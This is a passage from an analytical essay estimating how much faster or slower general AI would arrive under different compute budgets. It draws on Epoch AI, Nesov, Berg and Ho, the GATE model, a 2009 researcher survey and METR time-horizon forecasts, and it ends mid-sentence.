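
Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. It also argued that because nobody knows what a model trained with 1,000 times more compute would earn, investors prefer to fund a smaller increase and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. Sam Altman met disbelief in early 2024 when he tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres. If investors wait for results at every step, and each step takes longer than the one before, growth slows.

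By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its stock was growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, the company would have a trillion-dollar stock after 5.3 more years, around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI moved the date to around 2035. A simple version of the sum gives about the same answer. Suppose the first 2.2-fold step takes a year. Each such step is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each takes a third of a year longer than the last:

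1 + 1.34 + 1.68 + 2.03 + 2.37 + (a third of 2.71) ≈ 9.3 years

The length of the delay depends heavily on the rule. Epoch AI acknowledged that lead times might grow by as little as four months per tenfold increase, which would put the trillion-dollar stock at around 2032 under the same method.

So far the slowdown has not appeared in OpenAI's budget. Epoch AI's 2.2× came from the growth in OpenAI's annual spending on compute between mid-2024 and mid-2025, but the company plans to spend three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. One reason is that the largest buyers have ordered more before seeing results. By the end of September 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. Some of these run past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Firm orders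 let suppliers start building factories years before anyone knows how well the current models will sell.

However, more orders do not speed up factory construction. TrendForce expects the supply of server and AI-chip memory to grow by only 27% in 2027, even with new factories starting up in the second half of the year. Until memory makers can produce more, much of the extra money will therefore go to them through higher prices.

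### Cash flow and borrowing

Until recently the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of what their businesses earned. Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of the four firms and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before investment. Since GPT-4's release in 2023, capital expenditure had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would match operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

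The results for that quarter came close. Free cash flow, the amount left after capital expenditure, was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Over 12 months the four firms' combined free cash flow was still positive at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's alone fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Free cash flow at Google and Meta turned negative earlier than Epoch AI's trend lines implied, though Google's quarter included a European fine and a large bill for chips it meant to sell to others.

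All of these companies are profitable. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the quarter, while its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). A company can report a profit while its free cash flow is negative because accountants spread the cost of a server over about six years. Servers bought in 2026 will therefore reduce profits until the early 2030s, whether or not customers still want them by then.

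Companies can fill the gap by borrowing or selling shares, and they have begun to. Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity earlier in 2026, as The Decoder reported, and issued another $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. On Epoch AI's trend, the five firms' capital expenditure comes to $770 billion in 2026. If their operating cash flow matches that and then grows 23% a year while capital expenditure grows 70%, they would need about $360 billion from outside in 2027, $1.1 trillion in 2028 and $2.4 trillion in 2029. They could probably raise the first amount. The last would be hard to raise unless AI had greatly increased their cash flow, a possibility the extrapolation leaves out.

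Shareholders have already shown some reluctance. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it published its results, their worst day ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. They fell partly because its search business grew more slowly. Amazon's shares fell about 7%. Microsoft's rose, and it was the only one of the four firms whose free cash flow was still positive. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan", and described AI as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

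### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

The cloud companies' investments pay off only if their customers can pay for the computing power they rent. Two of the most important customers are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose revenue has grown very quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion one year later, and Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). By May 2026, Anthropic's had passed $47 billion.

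Revenue growth has since slowed. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter, when it had grown by 144%. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, although OpenAI said it was growing rapidly. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of about $10 billion.

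Both companies therefore depend on investors and lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic paid for the $50 billion of American data centres it announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, almost none of it owed by Anthropic.

Most of the money is for chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss. The debt comes in three classes:

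| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Class B lenders are paid last and have no guarantee, so the 2.75-point difference is the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth to class A2. A further $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres at five sites, which the cloud company Fluidstack rents and passes on to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of these lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

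Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the leading developers' growth. Investors had lent against Anthropic when it was much smaller than it is today, and accepted some of the risk without a guarantee. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts the same way through 2028.

Lenders took only 13% of the chip debt without Broadcom's guarantee, so the deal mostly tested their confidence in Broadcom. Twenty gigawatts at the same price would cost up to $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion as before, its guarantees would total about $600 billion, and at some point lenders would start to doubt Broadcom too. Google, which backs the data centres, now has negative free cash flow. These arrangements can probably finance the industry's next two years of growth, but the deal is weak evidence about whether they could support spending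 several times higher.

Anthropic has since raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The sale suggests that investors are still willing to finance a leading developer on a very large scale. But the company disclosed in its filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. To meet these commitments, Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing fast, unless it can renegotiate them or pass some of the capacity on to others.

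Some people in the business think finance is already the tighter limit. The Information, introducing a panel with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, described capital rather than compute as the main bottleneck. It cited a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030, which could cost nearly $7 trillion to meet. The three cloud companies are much smaller than Amazon or Google and have to borrow for most of what they build, so they would notice a shortage of money first. Credit can be the tighter limit for companies without strong guarantors even while those with them are short of chips.

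### Garfinkel's argument from 2019

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that the computing power used by the largest AI projects had been doubling about every three months. Many readers took this as a sign that very capable systems might arrive soon. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel (2019) pointed out that the same data also support the opposite conclusion.

Suppose people had believed that compute was doubling once a year when it was really doubling four times. The AI progress they had seen would be the same, so each doubling must have contributed only a quarter as much as they thought. They would also have overestimated how long the growth could last, since a budget that rises so fast soon reaches the limit of what anyone can pay. Ben Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, at a level people would find disappointing. He noted that in other fields,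 such as drug development, people treat rapidly rising research costs as bad news.

He allowed for one exception. If general intelligence needs some minimum amount of compute, perhaps about as much as a brain uses, then faster growth would reach that amount sooner, provided the growth lasted long enough. But he doubted that anyone could make every step of that argument convincing.

Garfinkel was right about the growth rate. OpenAI's trend of one doubling every three months implied that the compute used in the largest training run would grow about 1,000-fold in the two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero, but GPT-3 used only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Growth then settled at about 5× a year, compared with 16× under OpenAI's trend.

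He was wrong about what would follow. The slower growth lasted much longer than he had reason to expect, because the companies raised their capital expenditure eightfold between 2020 and 2026. The results were not disappointing either, partly because researchers found ways, such as reasoning models, to get more from each doubling. But his central point still applies. Training compute now grows 5× a year, which means it doubles 2.3 times a year. If budgets stopped growing and only chips improved, at 1.49× a year, it would double 0.6 times a year, about a quarter as often.

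### Nesov's estimate of 2050

Vladimir Nesov worked out in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) how long such a slowdown would last. He looked at the largest computing systems available for training a single model:

| Year | System | Speed in FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, used for GPT-4 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
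| 2028 | projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | projected | – | $770 billion |

The speed of AI computing systems grew about 3.55× a year from 2022 to 2026. Their cost had recently grown 2.35× a year, and better chips accounted for the rest of the increase in speed. Nesov considered $140 billion for one system barely plausible and $770 billion out of reach, unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, speed will increase only as chips improve, which he put at 1.4× a year. The systems of 2028 would be about 2,000 times faster than GPT-4's. At 1.4× a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 to 23 years, until about 2050.

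The date depends heavily on the growth rate after the slowdown. At the 1.49× a year that Epoch AI measured, the second increase would take 19 years. One reader expected chip factories to keep expanding after budgets levelled off and proposed 1.56× a year, which would shorten that to 17 years. Chip prices might also fall as demand weakened, because Nvidia and others earn large profits on each sale. Nesov calculated that removing those profits entirely would cut a system's cost by about 60%, but this could happen only once and would save less than three years.

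He also expected developers to run short of text. A sparse model trained on the 2028 system would ideally need about 1,400 trillion tokens, while one of the largest public collections of web pages held about 240 trillion before filtering. He suspected that training models to reason mostly drew out abilities they already had. This looks less likely after a year in which AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

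Spending has since risen faster than Nesov seemed to expect. Amazon's capital expenditure for 2026 alone is about one and a half times the cost of his $140 billion system. His judgement about 2030 has held up better, since a $770 billion system would take nearly two-thirds of the $1.2 trillion that analysts expect all the largest cloud companies together to spend that year. Epoch AI found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times the size of Grok 4's, should be technically feasible by 2030 if developers are willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

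If spending keeps rising for longer than Nesov assumed, developers will get more compute this decade, but growth will slow just as sharply afterwards. Two more years of growth at 3.55× a year would make the decade's increase about 25,000-fold instead of 2,000-fold. Repeating that increase at 1.4× a year would take 30 years, until about 2060.

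## How much sooner would a larger budget bring general intelligence?

Extra money mostly brings forward computing power that developers would have bought later anyway. How far forward depends on how fast compute is already growing. Suppose it grows by a factor g each year, and a bigger budget multiplies it by m from some date onward. The developer then reaches any given level of compute earlier by:

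years gained = log m / log g

If compute grows fourfold a year, a one-off tenfold increase equals about 1.7 years of growth (log 10 / log 4). At 2.5-fold annual growth, it equals 2.5 years.

| Yearly growth without the extra money | Compute doubled | Multiplied by 10 | Multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 5 months | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 4× | 6 months | 1.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
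| 1.49× (better chips only) | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 17 years |

If developers' compute keeps growing at recent rates, even a budget a thousand times larger would bring general intelligence only about five years sooner. The same increase would save far more time after budgets levelled off, because only better chips would then add to a developer's compute.

### Why AGI might not arrive earlier by the same amount

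A developer who reaches a certain level of compute 1.4 years early also has methods that are 1.4 years less advanced, so the model it trains will be weaker than one trained with the same compute later. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times more effective compute than a developer has now. If compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year. The wait is then:

- With no extra money: log 1,000 / log 15 ≈ 2.6 years
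- With ten times the compute and methods improving at the same pace: log 100 / log 15 ≈ 1.7 years
- With ten times the compute and methods improving twice as fast, at 9× a year: log 100 / log 45 ≈ 1.2 years

The tenfold increase brings AGI forward by about 10 months in the second case and 16 months in the third. Extra compute allows more experiments, so it would probably speed up progress in methods, but nobody knows by how much, and the doubling here is only an illustration.

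Ten times the money may also buy less than ten times the compute. If the new demand doubled the price of chips, the developer would get only five times as much, and the gain at fourfold growth would shrink from 1.7 years to 1.2. Lead times also limit the gain, since a data centre that takes two years to build would not bring AGI forward if it were already 18 months away.

### Epoch AI's national project

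In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how large a training run such a programme could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed that the US government would start the project, pool private companies' chips and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo at 0.8%, or $244 billion.

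They used the Apollo figure for three years:

- Hardware budget: 80% of $244 billion ≈ $195 billion a year
- Speed per dollar: 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s in the first year, improving 1.3× a year
- Rated speed after three years of buying: about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s
- Useful speed at 40% utilisation, with 8-bit numbers doubling the rate: about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP/s
- A run of 100 days: about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho described this estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP as about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, but dividing it by GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives only about 5,700. The multiple of 10,000 fits their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which lies between this estimate and a second one.

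For the second estimate, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and expected buyers there to add an average of $230 billion a year. That would give the country about 27 million H100-equivalents, which they thought could do 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. At the 40% utilisation used in the first estimate, the total would be closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

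They concluded that the project would put compute about two years ahead of schedule. The size of that lead depends on how fast the largest training runs would grow without the project. The project's run would be 500 times larger than Grok 3, released in February 2025. If the largest run grew fourfold a year, developers would reach that size in August 2029, 20 months after the project would. If it grew fivefold a year, developers would reach it around the end of 2028, and the project would gain only a year.

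Very little of this gain comes from extra money. The $244 billion a year is close to the $230 billion that Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend without any project. The project gets ahead by using the whole country's chips for one run. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would multiply the leading project's compute by four or five, which is worth about a year. Most of the remaining gain must come from giving a single run a larger share of the pooled chips than companies normally do.

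### Enough electricity for one run

Berg and Ho also asked whether the project could power all its chips in one place, the hardest case. They estimated that this would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. An earlier Epoch AI study found that a power plant of more than 3 gigawatts takes about five years to build. But companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity across the United States in 2027, much of it for data centres. Berg and Ho thought the government could send that equipment to one site for about $8 billion.

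The US government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, to get turbines and other parts sooner. Another option is to expand a site already under construction and take power from nearby plants. This would use about 2% of Texas's generating capacity for the Abilene site, or 6% of Pennsylvania's for one at Homer City.

The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 30 gigawatts. If the project's chips were all two years newer, and energy efficiency improved 40% a year as Berg and Ho assumed, the project would still need around 15 gigawatts. They also included 40% utilisation in the power calculation, which may explain much of the difference, but chips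 keep drawing power while they wait for data. A 15-gigawatt project would probably have to spread its training run over several sites.

Berg and Ho did not predict that a national project would happen, and they left out some serious difficulties. A war over Taiwan might persuade a government to start one, but it would also cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips. Developers also have to test their methods at intermediate sizes before they risk a very large run, and money does little to shorten that sequence of tests.

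### What a state could add to private spending

The four largest American builders of data centres now expect to spend about three times the hypothetical project's annual budget in 2026. If the United States still has 72% of the world's AI compute, it will hold about 38 million H100-equivalents by the end of December, more than the 27 million that Berg and Ho projected for a year later.

Another $244 billion a year would therefore add much less than it would have in 2025, because it would raise the four firms' combined budget by only about a third. If compute rose by the same proportion and was already growing fourfold a year, general intelligence would come two and a half months sooner. The actual gain would be smaller, because some of the money would go to higher prices.

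Concentrating chips on a single training run would still make a large difference. At 40% utilisation and the 16-bit speed used for earlier estimates, 38 million H100-equivalents could do 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That is 26 times the 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the largest run would have reached by December 2026 if compute kept growing fivefold a year, which would put the run two years ahead of the trend. A fifth of the chips would put it one year ahead.

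But to use all of the country's chips, the government would have to shut down most American AI services for more than three months, and customers of those services help pay for the next generation of chips. A fifth of the chips is a more plausible target, though that is still more than four times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

A government could also shorten some lead times. According to Epoch AI, American chip factories took about two and a half years to build between 2010 and 2020, while federal environmental reviews averaged four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. A project that needs a full review can thus take longer to permit than to build. Officials could speed up reviews, and builders could apply for permits before raising the money. Epoch AI found little evidence on how much time extra spending can save, and it expected lead times to slow growth even if a determined government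 shortened them.

Governments can also take risks that investors refuse. A government that wanted AGI for military reasons could order several generations' worth of capacity at once, without waiting to see what each one earned. This would matter most if investors stopped lending because revenue was disappointing.

### What governments have actually funded

No government has publicly funded anything close to the project that Berg and Ho described. The American programme closest to it in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 federal agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). That is about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

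The commitments cover research awards, datasets and laboratories for work on problems such as childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the design of nuclear weapon components. The Department of Energy chose 278 projects. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a project that uses AI to develop nuclear reactors faster (Nuclear News, *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, 2026). None of this pays for a training run aimed at general intelligence. Much of it is not new money for science either. Kovac reports that it will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other existing agencies, and that total federal funding for research will fall in 2027 (*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026).

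The European Union's plan is closer to a purchase of raw compute. On 30 July 2026, the EU invited companies to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the plan includes €10 billion of public money and that officials hope to attract €20 billion of private investment. The EU and its member states will buy computing time at the sites rather than own them, so that builders start with one large, reliable customer.

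If each chip counted as 2.3 H100-equivalents, like Google's TPUv7, seven sites of the minimum size would together have the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s. That is slightly less than OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025, and the European sites would serve many companies, universities and public bodies. They would also arrive late, since officials expect to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites should open within 18 months of that, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys supercomputers. Most of the public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, counted only about €1 billion as committed.

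Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that in October officials moved the bidding deadline from 12 November to 3 December because they had received no bids.

### GATE and the case for $25 trillion

Economists can also ask how much an earlier arrival would be worth. Epoch AI built a model of the world economy for this kind of question, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three connected parts:

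1. Investment in chips, data centres and research increases the stock of effective compute. Returns to research diminish, and expanding very quickly costs extra.
2. Developers use part of that compute to train models and the rest to run them. More training allows AI to do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and more compute for running it supplies more "digital workers" for those tasks.
3. Digital workers, people, machinery and natural resources together produce the world's output. People consume some of it, and the rest pays for more investment.

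An imaginary planner controls all investment and wants to maximize the total value of people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how much automation each amount of compute will bring.

The tasks in the model are complements, which means that a large supply of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Standard growth models represent this with a parameter ρ, which GATE sets at −0.65. Suppose AI can do a share a of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and everyone moves to the tasks that remain. In the usual formula, the economy's effective supply of labour is then multiplied by:

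(1 − a)^(1/ρ − 1)

That is about 2.5 with 30% of tasks automated, nearly 6 with half automated, and about 340 with 90% automated. The remaining human work holds output back until late in the process, but even partial automation is valuable. In GATE's default simulation, the world economy grows by more than 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks.

In that simulation, the planner does best by investing about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain the result mainly by the value of human work. Employers worldwide pay workers about $50 trillion a year, and fully automated systems could capture much of that. An investor who could collect all of it would recover $25 trillion by bringing full automation forward by six months, before discounting for the wait until the returns arrive. On this reasoning, existing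 budgets are far too small.

Potlogea and Ho also tried more cautious assumptions in the model. They first assumed that AI developers capture only a small part of the benefit of their research and so invest less in it. This barely changed the 2025 investment. They then added a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. Together, the two changes reduced the investment from 24% of world output to around 15%, which is still about $16 trillion.

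They did not treat the $25 trillion as a recommendation. They could not say exactly why it is so far above real spending, but they suggested that investors may expect regulation or special taxes, or may doubt that robots will make physical work cheap to automate. They also acknowledged that the model might be wrong in ways investors can see. Some of its other results are plainly too high, such as 23% growth for the world economy in 2027, which they called extremely unlikely. When Epoch AI launched the model, it had already called a similar investment figure unrealistic and advised readers not to treat the output as precise predictions (Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025)).

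Several of the model's assumptions raise its estimate of the optimal investment. One is that developers can automate every task if they accumulate enough compute. Another is that software can replace people at physical work without robots, and a third is that training data never runs short. Fast expansion costs more in the model, but the model does not explicitly include the years needed to build factories and power plants regardless of spending.

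Some AI researchers consider GATE too conservative because of other things it omits. It leaves out progress in technologies unrelated to AI, and it cannot represent a rapid cycle in which AI improves its own software without needing many more chips.

GATE gives good reason to think that a large investment could pay for itself if it brought automation forward by even a few months. It gives much weaker evidence that $25 trillion would have that effect, because nobody could have turned that much money into chips in 2025. The nine cloud companies that TrendForce follows will spend about 4% of that amount in 2026, and they are already driving up the price of memory.

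### What AGI researchers thought in 2009

In March 2009, long before anyone spent heavily on scaling, Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on general intelligence in Washington. They asked whether more money would bring general intelligence sooner. Eleven respondents were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked at research organisations or technology companies, and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 were actively doing AI research.

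AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives participants' predictions of when AI would reach four milestones: pass a Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, do as well as a third-grade pupil, produce science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass people. Participants were also asked how these dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Without that money, the median dates for passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Participants predicted that the extra funding would move the dates by only a few years.

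In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) reported that many participants thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, which money could not speed up. Others expected officials to spend the money badly, and several pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded state programme of the 1980s that had followed a single approach and failed. Some even thought a huge budget would slow progress, because researchers would become fundraisers and administrators. Several preferred modest grants to many groups with different ideas.

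The survey team thought these doubts were probably sincere, since the participants would have gained most from a larger budget. That is reasonable, but many of them worked on unfashionable ideas and might have expected a government to fund others.

The results are weak evidence for other reasons too. The sample was tiny, and a conference devoted to building AGI attracts people who think it is achievable fairly soon. Because of a typing error, some questions said $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so participants did not all consider the same increase. They may also have had different Turing tests in mind. Those who asked were told to imagine an hour-long conversation rather than a five-minute one, which a simple chatbot might pass by trickery.

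A gain of "a few years" is also more substantial than it sounds. At the growth rates of the 2020s, a thousandfold increase in compute gains only four or five years. Compute was growing much more slowly in 2009, so the same increase would have gained more time then, if researchers had known how to use it.

The participants did not know which method would work. No specific method won strong support from more than a few of them, and the most popular was probability theory. The scaling laws that made it possible to predict the gain from a larger neural network did not appear until 2020. In 2009, $100 billion would have had to pay for a search among many ideas, and the participants' doubts about that were reasonable. Their answers are a poor guide to how much the same sum would help a developer that already has a method that improves with compute.

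## How much later would it arrive if spending slowed or fell?

Lower spending delays AGI because a developer reaches each level of compute later and runs fewer experiments in the meantime, so its methods improve more slowly. The length of the delay depends on whether compute grows more slowly, stops growing (a freeze) or falls (a cut).

A spending cut would delay AGI much less if growth resumed afterwards. If a developer's compute fell tenfold and then grew fourfold a year as before, it would lose the same 1.7 years that a tenfold increase gains, and the experiments it couldn't run would add to the delay. If compute fell tenfold and stayed there, the delay could be decades.

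AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers on a version of this question, asking them to estimate how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if AI research had had only half as much of some input, such as funding. If a developer's compute still grew fourfold a year, halving it in every year of the decade would put the developer only six months behind. For hardware, the survey instead described prices that fell half as far on a logarithmic scale. In that case compute grows more slowly and the gap widens every year, so answers to the two questions are hard to compare.

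### When compute grows more slowly

The research organisation METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times paid professionals on most of its tasks, which are mainly in software. It then fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures to find the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. This 50% time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

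Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. They started from two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = constant × E^z ÷ A^b

C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is the unknown function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent z measures how much research effort rises with that compute, and b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The result follows in three steps:

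1. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at z/b times the growth rate of E. If A grew faster than that, ideas would get harder faster than experiments multiplied, and its growth would slow down again.
2. The time horizon grows γ times as fast as effective compute, whose growth rate is that of C plus that of A.
3. If developers divide research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E grow at the same rate. This gives:

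growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + z/b) × growth of research compute

Time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. The past ratio of the two growth rates is therefore enough to make a forecast. If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, its logarithmic growth rate halves, and the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

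Going from 8-hour tasks (a day's work) to 167-hour tasks (a month's work) is a 21-fold increase, or about 4.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, this takes 31 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the whole increase takes 61 months.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the theory is right, the time horizon rises as a fixed power of training compute when the training method stays the same. This can be tested on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 because the models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training method. Whitfill and colleagues measured the Llama horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores.

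They fitted a single slope to 30 data points and let each combination of model family and benchmark start from its own level. The slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, perhaps because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. The corrected slope was 0.454, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

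This is reasonable evidence for a power law over about four orders of magnitude, but it comes from only two model families. It also tests only part of the theory. Comparing models that share a method cannot show how much experiments contribute to better methods, which the forecast also depends on.

### Delays under OpenAI's projected spending

The team then applied the formula to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under that projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

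| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen in the slow years. The delays are also longer if the flattening among the largest models is real. In a version of the forecast that allows for it, one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

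The main forecast leaves out researchers and treats compute as the only thing that determines how fast algorithms improve. The team also ran a version that includes researchers, using an earlier estimate for OpenAI that gives labour twice the weight of experimental compute. In that version, halving compute growth slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, so labour contributed little of the growth. If AI made the effective workforce grow tenfold a year while compute grew fourfold, the same calculation would give a slowdown of 28%.

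### The faster trend of 2026

The seven-month trend is out of date. In January 2026, METR (2026) published results from a larger set of tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed at about six and a half months, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell to 4.3 months (131 days). The most recent trend is a doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

| Doubling time | From 8-hour to 167-hour tasks | With compute growth halved |
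|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 31 months | 61 months |
| 4.3 months | 19 months | 38 months |
| 3.6 months | 16 months | 32 months |

The last column probably overstates the delay in the lower rows. Under the theory, the time horizon grows at a constant rate when compute does. But the horizon's growth sped up even though Epoch AI found that additions to the world's AI computing capacity had grown at a fairly steady 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Something other than total compute therefore caused much of the acceleration. If that cause continued unchanged in a slowdown, halving compute growth would remove only half of the growth that produced the old seven-month doubling time. The time horizon would then double every 4.9 months, and the climb would take 21 months instead of 32.

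The extra growth may not last, however. Training by trial and error used little compute before 2024, so developers could expand it much faster than their total compute budgets. Once it takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. If spending slowed at the same time, the doubling time would lengthen for both reasons.

Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements in May 2026, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and at one doubling every seven months, the best models would not have reached 16 hours until spring 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant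 to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. That would move the dates above by about eight months at the old rate and four at the new one.

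A month-long horizon also doesn't amount to AGI. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and a skilled newcomer could start on them without knowing the project. Most jobs are messier, and agents do worse on messy tasks.

### When compute stops growing

In a freeze, the formula for steady growth would eventually bring progress to a halt, since it multiplies everything by a growth rate of zero. But algorithms keep improving for a while, because the existing chips can still run experiments. With E constant and no growth in labour, the equation for A gives:

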